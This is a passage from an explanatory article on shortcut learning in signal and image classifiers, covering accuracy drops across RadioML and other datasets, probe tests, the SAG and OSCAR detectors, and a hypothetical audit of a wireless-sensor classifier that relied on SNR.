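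Several differences between the datasets could explain the drop. The blog dataset has more varied symbol rates, pulse shapes and carrier offsets (the gap between the signal's frequency and the one the receiver is tuned to). Its SNR figures are also about 8 dB higher for the same signal, because they include only the noise in the signal's own band, while RadioML's include all the noise in the recording. But noise alone cannot explain the drop, because the networks trained on RadioML did not improve as the SNR rose.

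A strength shortcut probably does not explain these networks' results. All examples had the same total power, and RadioML has 4,096 signals of every type at each of its 26 SNRs, so the stated SNR could not indicate the type. The networks trained on the more varied dataset did better on the other dataset, which suggests that those trained on RadioML had seen too little variation.

Snoap (2023), in *Deep-Learning-Based Classification of Digitally Modulated Signals*, narrowed down the cause with two versions of the blog dataset. Both contain the same eight types, with similar symbol rates and pulse shapes, but their carrier offsets do not overlap. A carrier offset rotates the constellation, at most 33 times over a signal's 32,768 samples in the first version and between 328 and 655 times in the second. Guessing among the eight types gives 12.5% accuracy. A network trained on raw samples from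 the first version scored 97.5% on that version but 23.7% on the second, and one trained on the second scored 97.7% on that version but 25.7% on the first.

Snoap also trained networks on cyclic cumulants, statistics that describe how powers of the signal repeat over time and whose values don't depend on the carrier offset. These networks scored between 91.6% and 93.1% on both versions, so the types were still recognisable. In an earlier experiment, a network trained on raw samples from both versions together reached 94.5%. The versions also differed slightly in SNR range, so the comparison doesn't isolate carrier offset, but it is strong evidence that offset can cause such a collapse. Every type had the same range of offsets, so the difference in offset was an ordinary change of conditions and not a shortcut.

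Recordings of real transmissions give a similar result. Joly and colleagues' network was right 61.4% of the time on RadioML 2018, averaged over all SNRs, and 23.2% on their own recordings of the same 24 types. They had normalised every example. Accuracy again showed no clear rise with SNR, so noise does not explain most of the drop.

Receiver settings seem to matter more in *Analyzing and Characterizing Multi-Source Interference Effects at Jammertest Norway 2025* (2026), which trained models on different datasets and tested them all on the same field recordings of radio interference. With training data recorded indoors on the same family of receiver, accuracy ranged from 53.8% to 83.2% depending on the amplifier configuration. With simulated training data, it was 37.8%. The paper attributes the indoor range to receiver gain and reflections, but its comparison does not separate the two.

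Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues point out that a drop in accuracy on a separate collection doesn't show what caused it. The builder can look for the cause by changing one property of the new data at a time. Signal strength was probably the problem if matching the SNRs of the two classes restores the accuracy, but not if correcting the carrier offsets does.

### Reading SNR from internal features

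Another common test uses a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the nuisance variable from the network's internal values. If the probe can predict SNR, the network contains information about SNR, but its decisions don't necessarily depend on that information.

Suppose the last layer gives a shape score a weight of 1 and the SNR a weight of 0. A probe can recover the SNR perfectly from the layer's input, even though changing that value never changes the output. A probe for signal strength can even succeed on an untrained network, because random filters already respond to strength.

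*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on networks trained on biased and balanced data. One task was to recognise blond hair in portraits. In the biased training set, all but 50 of 10,000 pictures showed either a blond woman or a man who wasn't blond. A probe for gender scored nearly the same AUC on the network trained on this set (0.982) as on one trained on balanced data (0.972), although the balanced network was far more accurate on its worst combination of hair colour and gender.

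Balancing sometimes lowers probe scores. For one network design on chest X-rays, the probe's AUC for the patient's sex fell from 0.877 to 0.758. That is still well above chance, and a reader can't tell from that score alone which kind of network produced it.

Achara and colleagues also removed the direction the probe had found from the network's features, and the predictions hardly changed, even in the biased networks. A network may therefore still use the nuisance variable even if removing one direction has little effect, because its features may contain the same information in several forms.

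### Automated detectors

The tests so far require the builder to suspect a particular nuisance variable. Ibarra and colleagues, who planted spikes in time series, also designed a detector that needs only the trained network and its training data. It calculates how much the network's error L would change if sample t of a recording changed slightly, and averages this over the n_c examples of a class c:

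δ(t, c) = | (1/n_c) · Σ_i ∂L/∂x_it |

The score of the class is the largest of these values divided by their sum:

SAG(c) = max_t δ(t, c) / Σ_t δ(t, c)

If the network depends on a single moment in every recording, that moment makes up much of the sum. On GunPoint, whose recordings have 150 samples, the altered class scored 0.036 before the researchers added the spike and 0.218 afterwards. They report a shortcut when any class scores above 0.15.

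The researchers tested the detector on 24 datasets. It found the altered class in 19 of them and raised no alarms on the original data, but it also flagged the unaltered class in four altered datasets. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers tried 40 datasets and tested the detector only on the 24 in which the spike had visibly harmed the network. The highest score on original data was 0.146, just under the threshold, so other datasets could easily produce false alarms.

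The detector would very likely miss a shortcut based on overall level. Level affects every sample about equally, so no moment stands out. For a recording with 1,024 samples, a perfectly even spread gives a score of 0.001, lower than any score in the experiment.

Achara and colleagues propose OSCAR, a method for images that uses three networks. The first is the network under test, the second is trained on the same task with balanced data, and the third is trained to predict the nuisance variable. For each test image, an attribution method estimates how much each region contributed to each network's output. OSCAR ranks the regions by importance and takes each region's median rank over all test images, which gives one ranking per network.

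It then removes the part of the first and third rankings that the balanced network's ranking can predict, and correlates what is left. A high correlation means that the network under test relies on the same parts of the input as the nuisance classifier, more than the task alone would explain.

With strongly biased training data, this correlation was between 0.76 and 0.97 for the portraits and chest X-rays, and 0.89 for a set of brain scans. It fell as the researchers raised the share of counterexamples in the portrait and X-ray training data from 0.5% to 40%, becoming negative for the portraits and mostly moving towards zero for the X-rays. Achara and colleagues think the two results differ because the cues do. Gender shows in particular parts of a face, so a network that no longer uses it relies on other parts of the image. The effects of sex are more spread out in a chest X-ray, and come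 partly from the shadow of breast tissue.

Reducing the influence of the detected regions in a portrait network raised accuracy on the worst combination from 21% to 75%. Doing the same with randomly displaced regions left it at 21% on average. On X-rays, reducing the influence of the detected regions raised accuracy by 4 points for one network and lowered it slightly for another.

OSCAR needs labels for the nuisance variable and enough balanced data to train a network. A team that has both can also measure accuracy for each combination directly. OSCAR also locates the cue, but this requires an attribution method that works well and images in which the same region always shows roughly the same thing. Overall brightness is more diffuse than any cue in these experiments. It changes every region by the same amount, so a ranking of regions may not reveal it. Changing the gain tests for it directly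 and takes a few minutes.

### A worked audit

Suppose a team makes 40 recordings of each of two types of wireless sensor, A and B, cuts every recording into 100 pieces, and scales each piece to an average power of 1. On a random split, a network classifies 96% of the pieces correctly.

The team plots the finished files and finds that the two types have the same total power, because of the scaling, but different noise floors. These noise floors correspond to an average SNR of 17 dB for type A and 12 dB for type B, with a standard deviation of 4 dB in each. The formula from the introduction gives an accuracy of Φ(5/8), or 73%, from SNR alone. A random forest given power, noise floor and duration also scores 73% on unseen recordings, while 95% of the runs with shuffled labels score between 39% and 61%. The network could therefore use SNR to help distinguish the types.

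With whole recordings held out, the network's accuracy falls from 96% to 91%, so some of the first score came from recognising recordings. Changing the gain before the scaling step changes no predictions. The team then sorts the results on held-out recordings by SNR:

| SNR | Type A recordings | Accuracy | Type B recordings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12 dB | 4 | 60% | 20 | 97% |
| 12 to 17 dB | 16 | 90% | 16 | 90% |
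| Above 17 dB | 20 | 98% | 4 | 65% |

If the two types swapped SNRs, accuracy would be 77%. The pattern looks like a shortcut, but two of the six figures come from only four recordings each.

The team tests for the shortcut by adding noise to recordings. When noise lowers the 20 strongest type A recordings to below 12 dB, the network's accuracy on them drops from 98% to 63%, close to the 60% for recordings that were weak to begin with. Adding noise to the 20 strongest type B recordings in the same way raises accuracy from 85% to 96%. Noise can't make a waveform easier to read, so the network is treating noise as a sign of type B. A network that defaults to B when a waveform is unclear could also produce this result, but that default would not explain the errors on the strongest type B signals.

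Finally, the team tests the network on 20 recordings from another site, where distance did not depend on type. Accuracy there is 80%. Based on the table, the expected accuracy is 84% with equal SNRs in both classes, so losing the correlation between distance and type can account for 7 points of the 11-point drop. The other 4 could come from different equipment or from chance.

The team decides not to release the network. According to the log, the type B sensors were usually farther from the receiver. Discarding recordings until the SNRs match would leave only 24 of each type. Recording only the missing combinations would create a new cue. Every new type A recording would be weak and every new type B recording strong, so session and SNR together would reveal the type. Instead, the team keeps the 24 matched recordings of each type and records both types at both distances in new sessions, adding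 16 weak and 16 strong recordings of each.

After retraining, the nuisance-only baseline scores 51%, and added noise lowers accuracy for both types. The network scores 88% on held-out recordings, three points lower than before. It also scores 88% when the SNRs of the two types are swapped as in the first test, up from 77%. The team releases this network and publishes the accuracy for each type and SNR range along with the average.
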